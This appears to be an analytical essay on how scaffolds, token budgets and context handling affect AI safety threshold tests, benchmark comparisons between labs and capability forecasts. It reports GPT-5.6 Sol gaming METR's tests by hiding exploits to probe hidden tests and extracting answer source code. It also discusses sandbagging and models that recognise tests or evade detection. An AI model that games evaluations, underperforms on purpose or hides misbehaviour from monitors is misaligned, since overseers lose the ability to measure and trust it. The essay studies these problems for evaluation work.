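Under OpenAI's rules on elicitation, evaluators should try to measure everything an adversary could extract from the model, using the highest system settings, a version that rarely refuses, and "the best presently-available scaffolds". Because scaffolds keep improving, OpenAI regards any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" and promises to reassess its evaluations as needed. A significant new feature can also bring an existing model back under review if it makes the earlier capability report out of date. The notes feature OpenAI planned for Codex might qualify, but OpenAI itself decides whether it does.

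Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI is rewriting the framework because its models are approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. Version 2, from April 2025, still appears to apply. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. After more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded in September that the model met the threshold "with the right tools and access". The framework's definition also refers to a "tool-augmented model", so OpenAI is judging what the model can do with tools, and a test with poor tools can't establish whether the model meets the threshold. OpenAI also asks whether it can rule out a capability, which is more cautious than asking whether a test has demonstrated it, because uncertainty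 about δ then counts against the model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no comparable rule about scaffolds. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. Anthropic promises to "put significant effort into investigating" the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations, but says it can't yet specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

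Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* were more specific. The 2023 policy included using 1% of compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these figures with a requirement to match the "expected efforts of potential adversaries" and to estimate informally how later research would affect performance. It explained that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to set a precise buffer. Version 2.2, now superseded, still required a model without stronger safeguards to be "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

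Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report covering all its public models every three to six months. It publishes an analysis sooner if it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Anthropic wrote these conditions with new models in mind, so it would probably not cover a better scaffold for an existing public model until the next regular report.

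One of Anthropic's thresholds, for automated AI research, includes a limit on cost. A model can meet it by substituting for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the human cost. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, for example, an agent could spend $10,000 on a 20-hour task and still qualify. The most expensive run in UK AISI's March cyber tests cost less than $60. An evaluator with a similar budget may stop testing at far less spending than this threshold allows.

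METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies, including version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. According to METR, seven of the companies, including Google DeepMind, intend to test models "in a way that does not underestimate the full capabilities". Google DeepMind defines its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, by the minimum capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm. By that definition, an ability should count even if the evaluators' scaffold failed to bring it out.

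Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable levels of risk in terms of model capabilities, including at least one level that the model hasn't reached. A claim that the model is below that level depends on the scaffold and budget used to test it, as any measurement does. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Code and California law, but the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

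### What developers publish about threshold tests

Outsiders can judge the size of δ only if they know how the developer ran the test. AISI has asked evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell a weak model from a tightly constrained one. In March 2026, it found that some organisations published these limits but that the practice was inconsistent.

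The frameworks allow this inconsistency. OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its tests, the evaluations for each risk category and the reasoning behind its decision. Anthropic commits to documenting each model's evaluations and their results. Neither explicitly promises to disclose the compaction method, memory tools or token budget. A developer could therefore meet its commitments while publishing a score that outsiders cannot properly interpret.

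Failed attempts to raise a score are worth publishing too. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* asks the institute's researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot, fix obvious failures in the scaffold, and report both positive and negative results. Unlike a single score from one scaffold, repeated failures to raise the score with several well-designed scaffolds and larger budgets are evidence that δ is small.

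### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how evaluators can reach a threshold judgement when their main measurement fails. OpenAI gave METR access to the model, its private reasoning, and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. It also supplied a guide for outside assessors on setting up Codex, which should help because METR had described its own adaptation of Codex in February as rough.

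METR began running its software tasks to estimate Sol's time horizon, but detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. On one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depends heavily on how METR counts these attempts.

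| Cheating attempts counted as | 50% time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Missing data | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Successes | Over 270 | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The middle estimate has an upper limit of more than five years of full-time work because discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks most informative about the horizon. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

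The scaffold may also have influenced these results through cheating. METR believes that a scaffold's prompts and a task's wording can affect how often a model cheats. Two scaffolds could therefore give different horizons even if the model were equally good at solving the tasks honestly with either one.

METR still concluded that Sol didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, which requires fully automated AI research. Other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities suggested that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. METR's conclusion is plausible, because full automation is a very demanding standard. But a comparison with earlier models is only as reliable as the evidence that those models were below the threshold. If evaluators underestimated those models by testing them with weak scaffolds, the same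 error carries over to METR's conclusion about Sol.

A confidentiality agreement also required OpenAI to review and approve METR's post. METR writes that the review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### A hypothetical threshold

To show what small token budgets can miss, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Suppose a developer sets a threshold of 20% on 100 hacking tasks, tests this model with 2 million tokens, and finds that it solves five. The 95% Wilson interval runs from about 2% to 11%, so the low score doesn't seem to be due to chance, and the developer declares the model below the threshold. With 50 million tokens, the same model would score 30%, ten points above the threshold.

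If the model gains 5.4 points with each doubling of the budget, as in the earlier calculation, it reaches the trigger at

2 million × 2^((20 − 5)/5.4) ≈ 14 million tokens.

The table applies several possible rules to this model, using its expected score in each case.

| Rule | Result | Would it catch the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Use the upper end of the 95% interval at 2 million tokens | 11% | No |
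| Act at 15%, a 5-point margin | 5% | No |
| Act at 10%, a 10-point margin | 5% | No |
| Act at 5%, a 15-point margin | 5% | Only just |
| Test with six times the budget | 19% | No |
| Repeat the same test after six months | 5% | No |
| Double the budget until the score reaches 20% or stops rising | 21% at 16 million tokens | Yes |
| Test with 50 million tokens | 30% | Yes |

Even the 15-point margin is unreliable. If each task had an independent 5% chance of success, the model would solve five or more in only 56% of tests. With 50 million tokens and a 30% chance on each task, it would reach the trigger in about 99% of tests.

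Repeating the test on a schedule achieves nothing here unless the developer also changes the setup. A better scaffold would raise the score in much the same way as a larger token budget. A scaffold that needed half as many tokens for the same results would add 5.4 points at any given budget. It would have to be about seven times as efficient as the current one to raise the score at 2 million tokens to the trigger.

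The larger test isn't especially expensive. At AISI's average of about $10 per run with a 50-million-token limit, five attempts at each of the 100 tasks would cost about $5,000. The evaluators could also use the same runs to calculate scores at smaller budgets by checking how many tokens the agent had used when it succeeded, provided that information about the larger budget didn't change its approach.

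### Ways to guard against a weak test

OpenAI's rule of using the best available scaffold is a sensible start, but finding that scaffold takes work. The best choice can differ between models, and a search may pick one that happens to suit the test. When Yao and colleagues chose the best scaffold for each model on some tasks, average scores on the remaining tasks hardly changed. OpenAI's plans for Codex suggest that the best available scaffold can also be out of date within weeks.

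A safety margin can cover improvements that nobody has made yet, but choosing its size is difficult. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. A buffer of six times the training compute would cover only the bottom of that range. In the tests of context handling described earlier, effects ranged from almost nothing on many coding tasks to 80 points on ARC-AGI-3. If developers allowed for an 80-point improvement on every test, nearly every model would cross every trigger.

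False alarms waste money and time. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the runs it covers, Constantin reports, and the company paused reinforcement learning for about two weeks after its August findings. Such measures may be well worth taking for a dangerous model, but the money and time they require are a reason not to set margins arbitrarily wide.

Periodic retesting lets a developer respond to improvements as they appear, although the model remains in use between tests. It helps only if the developer can still act on the results. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards or withdraw it. A company can't recall weights (the files that contain the trained model) once it has released them, so it has to anticipate later improvements before the release. OpenAI's framework partly addresses this by calling for tests that include fine-tuning if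 the company will release the weights.

Evaluators can justify a budget by matching it to a likely attacker's resources. AISI distinguishes attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field and access to computing. Irregular, AISI's partner in the March tests, proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. In AISI's and Irregular's tests on difficult tasks, this cost fell at first as the budget grew and later rose, because some of the extra tokens went to runs that had already failed.

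Testing with the budget that uses the fewest tokens per success doesn't always reveal the most danger. The hypothetical model uses about 40 million tokens per success with the small budget and up to 167 million with the large one. An attacker who would accept any target would therefore do better with many short attempts, while one who must reach a particular difficult target may need a long run.

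Repeated attempts complicate the trigger further. Fifty million tokens would allow 25 attempts of 2 million each. If every attempt at every task has an independent 5% chance of success, the model will solve about 72% of tasks at least once. If it always solves the same 5% of tasks and never solves the others, the figure stays at 5%. A trigger based on the average success rate of one attempt can't distinguish these cases, so evaluators need to report how often the model succeeds at each task.

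Estimates of an attacker's resources are the best basis for setting the test budget, even though they can be wrong and computing gets cheaper. Evaluators can then look for the best scaffold at that budget and retest when the budget or the best scaffold changes. That way, the safety margin has to cover only the improvements they expect before the next test.

### How large a margin the null results justify

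Someone could object that this exaggerates the problem. METR found no significant difference between scaffolds for two leading models, and Liu and Han found most of their comparisons equivalent to within 5 points. If competent scaffolds perform about equally, a 5-point margin should be enough, and a larger margin would delay useful models for little benefit.

This is reasonable for software tasks that rarely fill the context window, provided that the model works properly with the scaffold. But Liu and Han didn't test much larger budgets. The hypothetical model gains 25 points from a larger budget with the same scaffold, and a 5-point margin is too small to cover that gain. AISI found that recent models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical cyber evaluations allow.

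METR raised the budget for Claude Opus 4.5 and saw little change in its time horizon. AISI acknowledges that METR's results suggest AISI's findings may not hold for all software tasks. The margin should therefore depend on the kind of task and the pattern of results across runs. A small margin is defensible if scores stop rising well before the budget runs out and few runs end because the context window is full. If scores are still rising at the limit, finding little change on other tasks doesn't justify a small margin.

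### Attackers and unexpected behaviour

Evaluators can estimate what people could do with a model by acting as attackers themselves. If the evaluators have at least as much skill, time and computing power as the attackers they have in mind, and know the same published methods, those attackers are unlikely to do much better. This argument is stronger when the evaluators use better scaffolds and larger budgets.

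It is harder to set limits on how the model itself will behave in situations unlike the test. A model might deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging, or it might behave well in every test and badly in some unfamiliar situation. Giving the model more tokens and tools doesn't rule out either possibility. Under OpenAI's framework, evaluators can respond to sandbagging by finding an elicitation method that overcomes it or by assuming a conservative upper bound on what the model can do. Training the model to do its best on similar tasks may help, but not if it underperforms only on the real test, because the training would then have no underperformance to correct.

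Context management matters for both problems, but each needs a different test. To estimate what an attacker could achieve, evaluators want a scaffold that loses as little useful information as possible. To learn how a deployed agent will behave, they also need to test it in the scaffold that users have, including its faults, because the model is in a new situation when a rule is missing from its summary. An evaluator who used only a scaffold that preserved every rule would have missed the violations that Chen's office agents committed after compaction.

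Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities or severe hidden misalignment. Anthropic lists as limitations that the models' covert capabilities may be stronger, and that they may recognise tests more often, than it believes. Stronger elicitation can reduce the first uncertainty, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently no matter how good the scaffold is.

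METR focused on capability in its evaluation of Sol because it considers capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models. It was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. METR writes that it could become more concerned if a future model showed far fewer faults, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. It argues that evaluators can't settle this with ordinary tests before release and need deep access to a developer's internal systems. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

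## Comparing scores from different laboratories

Most people who compare models see only two percentages, each published by the company that built the model, whereas an assessor inside a company can choose the scaffold and read the logs. If one company reports *f*(*m*₁, *s*₁, *b*₁, *T*) and another reports *f*(*m*₂, *s*₂, *b*₂, *T*), the difference combines the effects of the model, the scaffold and the budget, plus noise. Readers can use the scores to compare the two complete systems on those tasks, but they can compare the models themselves only if the scaffolds and budgets match, or if the gap is too large for a mismatch to explain.

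### Three releases in September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. All three reported scores on DeepSWE v1.1, a set of 113 long software tasks. The table shows what they disclosed about those scores in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), OpenAI's announcement and Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*. Some details of Meta's run come from Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026), which describes Meta's evaluation report.

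| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Muse Spark 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 67.4% | 74.1% | 75.4% |
| Scaffold | Not stated | Not stated | mini-SWE-agent |
| Compaction | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, but this scaffold normally has none |
| External memory | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Token budget | Not stated; context window of at most 1 million | Not stated | Not stated |
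| Reasoning effort | Max | Whichever level scored highest | Max |
| Runs per task | 5 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Margin of error | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

DeepSWE has a public leaderboard that runs every model in mini-SWE-agent and publishes uncertainty ranges. Meta took its rivals' scores from that leaderboard but tested its own model, Muse Spark, itself. Tenten found that the leaderboard still didn't list Muse Spark on September 4. OpenAI's figures for Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and its own GPT-5.6 Sol match the leaderboard when rounded, and its figure for Fable 5.1 is the one Anthropic published. One row of OpenAI's table therefore probably combines scores from three sources.

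Muse Spark's lead over Astra is 1.3 points, or about one and a half tasks. For single runs on two separate samples of 113 tasks, the margin of error on the difference would be about 11 points. Testing both on the same tasks and repeating the runs would narrow that margin, but probably not enough to establish so small a lead. OpenAI also raises its scores slightly by reporting the score from whichever effort level did best. For example, if six levels were equally good and each score had a standard error of 1.5 points, the highest score would be about 1.9 points too high on average.

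Fable's score is 7 to 8 points lower, but Anthropic's explanation involves the hidden tests, not scaffolds. It reviewed failed attempts and found that some tests accepted only one reference solution and rejected equally valid code, such as code that checked its inputs more strictly. Anthropic doesn't say how often this happened. Without that number or the name of the scaffold, readers can't tell how much of the gap reflects weaker programming.

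### When a company names its scaffold

Anthropic discloses far more about its run of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks. It ran Fable 5.1 in Claude Code's "bare" mode at maximum effort, with 15 attempts at each task, and reports 55.8%. OpenAI reports 57.9% for Astra but doesn't name a scaffold.

Anthropic gives standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points for its models. The lower figure is what the usual formula gives for 990 independent attempts at Fable's success rate:

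√(0.558 × 0.442 / 990) ≈ 0.016.

The margin of error on Fable's score alone is then about 3 points, more than the gap between the two models. Estimates of how the models would do on other tasks of this kind are more uncertain, because 15 attempts at one task provide less information than attempts at 15 different tasks. If Fable always solved some tasks and never solved the rest, the margin of error on its estimate would be about 12 points.

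The order also depends on safeguards. Claude Mythos 5.1, which is not available to the public, has the same weights as the public Fable 5.1 but fewer restrictions on biology and cybersecurity. It scored 60.9%, which puts it ahead of Astra, while Fable 5.1 is behind.

Scores seem fairly reproducible when evaluators use the same known scaffold. Using Claude Code, Anthropic measured 52.3% for Claude Opus 5 and 42.0% for Fable 5, while the public leaderboard lists 51.8% and 44.5% with the same scaffold. Anthropic believes the new version of the benchmark has reduced the influence of scaffold differences, including compaction, by allowing more time and, for some tasks, more memory. It gives no figures, but the claim is plausible, since compaction stopped helping in the Bud ContextCompact experiment when slow summaries used up the limited running time.

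A large gap can support a conclusion about the models even when their scaffolds differ. On the same leaderboard, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3% in Codex, 18.5 points below Fable 5.1 in Claude Code. OpenAI builds Codex for its own models, so it is unlikely to suit GPT-5.6 Sol badly, and few controlled coding experiments have found that switching between scaffolds that suit a model changes its score this much. Fable 5.1 is very probably the stronger model on these tasks.

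### Checking a model that appears in both tables

Readers can sometimes detect a mismatch by comparing the scores of a third model that both companies list. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, the companies' tables show widely different scores for the same two models.

| AutomationBench score | Meta's table | OpenAI's table | Anthropic's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.3 | 26.9 | 26.9 |
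| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.7 | 18.1 | 19.6 |
| The company's new model | 49.6 | 41.4 | 31.4 |

Astra is probably better than Muse Spark 1.3, although its reported score is lower (41.4 against 49.6). Astra scores 14.5 points above Opus 5 in OpenAI's table, while Muse Spark scores slightly below Opus 5 in Meta's. Opus 5 scores much higher in Meta's table than in OpenAI's, possibly because the companies used different scaffolds, versions of the benchmark or scoring rules.

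When two laboratories report scores for a third laboratory's model, agreement between the scores is weaker evidence about their testing methods than disagreement. Meta and OpenAI give nearly identical DeepSWE scores for Opus 5 (74.0 and 73.7), but both scores seem to come from the public leaderboard, so we can't infer from them how either company ran its own model.

Even the tasks can differ between laboratories that use the same benchmark name. For Opus 5's partial-credit score on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, Anthropic reports 75.4%, OpenAI 70.2% and Meta 68.3%. Anthropic used a newer release with further fixes to the tasks and grading, and OpenAI used a subset that works offline.

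Companies do disclose some important limits. Anthropic capped Humanity's Last Exam at a million tokens per question and didn't use compaction. The cap matters because McFadyen and colleagues found that scores on that exam keep rising with larger budgets. OpenAI explains in a footnote that a 300-turn limit artificially lowered Sol's score on a set of recent software vulnerabilities to 5.5%. Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits, but OpenAI's table still lists the 5.5% beside Astra's 39.0%.

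### Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The ranking of two newer models depends on which scaffolds are used. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard scaffold. His *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% with the standard scaffold and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. Fable leads by almost 9 points when both models use the standard scaffold, but Astra appears 21 points ahead if its score with the adapted scaffold is compared with Fable's standard score.

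Fable 5.2 almost certainly had an adapted run as well. ARC Prize's *Results* lists it at 97.72% and GPT-6.2 at 100.00%. Fable 5.2's score is so far above 79% that it would be very hard to explain without a change of scaffold.

| ARC-AGI-3 score (%) | Standard scaffold | Adapted scaffold (inferred for Fable) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 97.7 | 18.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 | 29.7 |
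| Leader | Fable by 8.7 | Astra by 2.3 | |

Astra gained 11 points more than Fable, but this doesn't show that Astra's adapter is better, because Fable could have gained at most 21 points before reaching the maximum score. Astra's 2.3-point lead equals little more than one game out of 55, and ARC Prize normally runs each setup only once. Both models have nearly solved the benchmark with their developers' own methods for carrying context, so those scores can no longer rank them. The standard scaffold still separates them, but partly because of how well each model writes notes.

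The adapted runs may not have been equivalent either. Each provider stores and compacts reasoning differently, so two models could both run with adapters and still keep different amounts of information.

### How well rankings agree across scaffolds

Zhang and colleagues argue that researchers rarely disclose the scaffold and almost never hold it constant when they compare models. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard was a response to this problem, and researchers can now use its data to estimate how often changing the scaffold would change a ranking. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed 30,859 attempts across the leaderboard's nine benchmarks and 13 from another collection.

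Their main measure, inter-scaffold reliability, works like the agreement between two examiners who mark the same students. They split the variation in results into several parts. Write σ²_M for lasting differences between models, σ²_IM for differences in which tasks suit which model, σ²_MA for the model-scaffold interaction, σ²_e for what remains, and *n* for the number of tasks. The reliability is

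ρ = (σ²_M + σ²_IM/*n*) / (σ²_M + σ²_IM/*n* + σ²_MA + σ²_e/*n*).

The numerator contains the differences between models that would be the same under any two scaffolds running the same tasks. The last two terms of the denominator contain the differences that change with the scaffold. If ρ is 1, every scaffold ranks the models identically, and if it is 0, one scaffold's ranking gives no information about another's.

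Hardy and colleagues estimate a reliability of 0.151 for Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, and 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce scientific results. If model scores follow a bell curve, two scaffolds rank two randomly chosen models in the same order with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the reliability. This probability is about 55% for Online-Mind2Web, close to the 50% expected by chance, and 82% for CORE-Bench Hard.

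Both estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.577 for Online-Mind2Web and from 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard. The intervals don't overlap, so agreement probably differs between the two benchmarks, but the true agreement on Online-Mind2Web could be anything from none to moderate.

The main reason is that each of the nine benchmarks has only two or three scaffolds. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks but only two scaffolds, so it provides only one comparison between scaffolds. Many combinations of model and scaffold are also missing. On USACO, a set of programming contest problems, only one of the 13 models ran in both scaffolds.

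These values also depend on which scaffolds and models were on the leaderboard. Its general-purpose scaffold suits some models very badly, as the 34-point gaps on software tasks showed, so two well-made scaffolds might rank models the same way more often. But models of nearly equal strength would be harder to rank than a leaderboard's usual mix of strong and weak ones.

In the same data, rankings of complete systems (a model paired with a scaffold) were much more reliable than rankings of models alone. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete systems and between 0.148 and 0.841 for models. A leaderboard can therefore be a poor guide to the best model even when it identifies the best agent with some confidence. Hardy and colleagues also found that numerical scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark, which matters for safety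 thresholds because they depend on the score itself.

### Three designs for a fair comparison

The right scaffold depends on what evaluators want to know. The number of attempts below assumes six models, 100 tasks and five runs per task.

| Design | Question it answers | Attempts | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common scaffold | Which model does best in this scaffold? | 3,000 | Favours models that suit the scaffold |
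| Each provider's preferred scaffold | Which complete system does best? | 3,000 | Favours companies that invest more in their scaffolds |
| Every model in four scaffolds | Which model does best across scaffolds like these? | 12,000 | Depends on which scaffolds the evaluators choose |

At $10 per attempt, the first two designs would each cost $30,000 and the third $120,000.

Testing every model in a common scaffold is the simplest approach and removes differences in tools and limits. Zhang and colleagues endorse this design as valid but note that the ranking holds only for the chosen scaffold. This matters in practice because a model can be trained to work with a particular scaffold. In an announcement quoted by Willison, Meta says it trained Muse Spark 1.2 together with its own scaffold, Muse Code, including Muse Code's compaction and its use of subagents (helper agents that take on parts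 of a task). If Meta trained version 1.3 the same way, that version's DeepSWE run in mini-SWE-agent left out features the model had learned to use.

A very simple shared scaffold can also favour models with large context windows. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 on ProgramBench in mini-SWE-agent, and some runs used the whole million-token window. A model with a smaller window would have had to stop sooner, even if compaction might have let it continue in its developer's product.

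Providers' preferred scaffolds are the best choice for someone deciding which product to buy. They can also be a good starting point for a threshold test, although a developer's product isn't always the scaffold that gets the most from its model. Attempts in these scaffolds cost about the same as in a common scaffold, but evaluators have to maintain several changing products and make sure their limits are comparable. A developer of open-weight models may have no scaffold of its own, in which case someone else has to choose one.

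Running every model in several scaffolds is the only one of these designs that measures the interaction. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting how much scores vary with the model and with the scaffold, and how often two models change places. This doesn't have to take four times as many attempts, because evaluators can use fewer tasks per scaffold. With *n* tasks and *k* scaffolds, Hardy and colleagues give the reliability of a model ranking as

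σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_IM/*n* + σ²_MA/*k* + σ²_e/(*nk*)).

With illustrative values of 1 for σ²_M, 1 for σ²_IM, 0.5 for σ²_MA and 3.3 for σ²_e, running 100 tasks in one scaffold gives a reliability of 0.65, and adding tasks cannot raise it above 0.67. Running 25 tasks in each of four scaffolds also takes 100 attempts per model but gives a reliability of 0.83. The benefit would disappear if models and scaffolds hardly interacted. Setting up and debugging four scaffolds also takes work that the formula leaves out.

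The leaderboard data show the same limit. Even with infinitely many similar tasks, reliability would rise by at most about 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks, and on Online-Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153. To rank agents by general ability, Hardy and colleagues recommend spreading the tasks over different benchmarks. With the same number of tasks, projected reliability would rise from about 0.44 for one benchmark to 0.75 for nine. They estimate that about 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set.

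ARC Prize runs a model in both its own standard scaffold and a provider's adapter, which is a reasonable compromise when evaluators can't test every model in every scaffold. This shows whether the order of two models changes, but two scaffolds are too few to estimate how often it would change in general.

### What a report needs to state

Zhang and colleagues want evaluators to disclose how a scaffold builds the model's context, handles tool calls and checks outputs. Tenten recommends recording the exact model version, the reasoning effort, the scaffold and who ran the test. Someone trying to reproduce a long run would also need these details about context management:

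- **Scaffold:** its name and version, the system prompt and tools, and any changes to its defaults.
- **Context window:** its size in tokens, and how much of each tool result the model sees.
- **Shortening:** the method, the trigger, the parts kept word for word, the summary prompt and the model that writes the summaries.
- **Reasoning:** whether the scaffold keeps the model's private reasoning, and for how many turns.
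- **External memory:** what the agent can save and search, what the store contains at the start, and whether it persists between tasks.
- **Limits:** the maximum tokens, turns, time and cost, which tokens count, and how the evaluator scores a run that reaches a limit.
- **What happened:** how many runs filled the window, how often they compacted, and how many stopped at each limit.

The last item shows how much the other settings mattered. For example, if no run came close to filling the context window, a missing compaction prompt hardly affects the comparison.

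The settings and scaffold used to produce a score should appear next to it. OpenAI's footnote on Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result mentions two changed settings but doesn't name them. TNW acknowledges that its launch coverage left out the difference in scaffolds.

Even full disclosure wouldn't make every score reproducible, because a provider that compacts context on its own servers can change its method without changing the model's name. Evaluators can at least record the date and the interface version, and publish the visible parts of their run logs. Outsiders could then see what each agent did before and after a compaction, even if they couldn't see what the compaction kept.

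## Forecasts built on weakly equipped agents

A weak scaffold or a small budget can mislead forecasters comparing models released years apart, just as it can mislead someone comparing two laboratories. Forecasters often fit a straight line to the logarithm of models' time horizons and extend it to predict when agents will manage a week's or a month's work. If the evaluators' setup is too weak, the line may sit too low (an error in level) or rise too slowly (an error in trend).

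### Level and trend

Suppose that time horizons measured with a weak setup grow as

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*D*),

where *t* is the time in months, *H*₀ is the horizon at the start and *D* is the doubling time. If a better scaffold or a larger budget multiplies every model's horizon by *k*, the new curve is

*k* × *H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^((*t* + *D* log₂ *k*)/*D*).

This is the old curve moved earlier by *D* log₂ *k* months. The growth rate stays the same, and every forecast date moves earlier by that amount, which is one doubling time if *k* is 2 and three if *k* is 8.

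The growth rate changes only if *k* differs between old and new models. If *k* itself doubles every *G* months, the doubling time with the better setup, *D*′, is given by

1/*D*′ = 1/*D* + 1/*G*.

In that case the weak setup understates the growth rate, and the error grows the further ahead the forecast goes. If *k* shrinks over time, the weak setup overstates it.

### Cyber horizons at two budgets

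AISI has measured both effects on its shorter cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the 80% time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. The institute later recalculated the horizons at larger budgets, counting a run as a success only if it had succeeded within the budget in question. At the frontier, AISI puts the horizon at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million, so *k* is about 7. If *k* were the same for every model, forecast dates would move forward by

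4.7 × log₂ 7 ≈ 13 months.

In another study of offensive hacking, the research firm Lyptus found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. At that rate, the shift would be 16 months.

But *k* doesn't seem to be the same for every model. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The table shows how much this could change a forecast of when agents will reach a 40-hour horizon.

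| Assumption | Horizon now (hours) | Doubling time (months) | Months until 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens | 2 | 4.7 | 20 |
| 50 million tokens, same trend | 14 | 4.7 | 7 |
| 50 million tokens, trend 60% steeper | 14 | 2.9 | 4.5 |

The last row combines numbers from different periods, so it isn't a sound forecast. The 4.7-month doubling time covers models from late 2024 to February 2026, while the 60% figure compares two fits to the past year's models, and AISI's summary doesn't give the doubling time for either fit. The 13-month shift also assumes that *k* is constant, but a steeper trend would make *k* grow. If the small-budget doubling time had been 4.7 months throughout the year, *k* would have grown from about 2.4 to 7, and the gap between the two curves from 6 months to 13. Nobody knows whether the gap will keep growing at that rate.

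The 14-hour figure is uncertain. When AISI published the 4.7-month estimate, the longest task in the suite took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the small budget. AISI wrote then that without the cap, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. The later estimates come from a statistical fit that can produce a horizon beyond the longest task, but little data from long tasks supports it.

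AISI varied the budget but not the scaffold, so its *k* doesn't measure the effect of better tools, memory or retained reasoning. The value is also specific to these tasks and models. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt on software tasks but saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. In a joint testing exercise described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit its token limit in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but substantially raising the limit made almost no difference, so its *k* was close to 1. The model seems to have spent its tokens on approaches that weren't working.

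### METR's case for the trend

METR's researchers accept that any single time-horizon estimate may be wrong and put more weight on the slope of the trend. In a post for METR, one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors argues that the important results were the doubling time of six to seven months and the extrapolation to month-long tasks in 2030. Whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds hardly affects the slope, because the horizons span several orders of magnitude.

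METR's argument is convincing for the long-run trend but much weaker for the recent one, which forecasters often rely on because progress seems to have sped up. A doubling time of 6.4 months gives about 13 doublings in seven years. If *k* had risen from 1 to 7 over those seven years, it would have added 2.8 doublings, and the true doubling time would be 5.3 months, a modest correction. But if *k* had risen from 1 to 7 within one year, it would have cut a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.2.

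METR partly tested its own claim in January 2026, when it released Time Horizon 1.1. It expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, moved from its own evaluation software, Vivaria, to Inspect, and re-estimated 14 models. METR reports these doubling times:

| Models included | Old estimate (days) | New estimate (days) |
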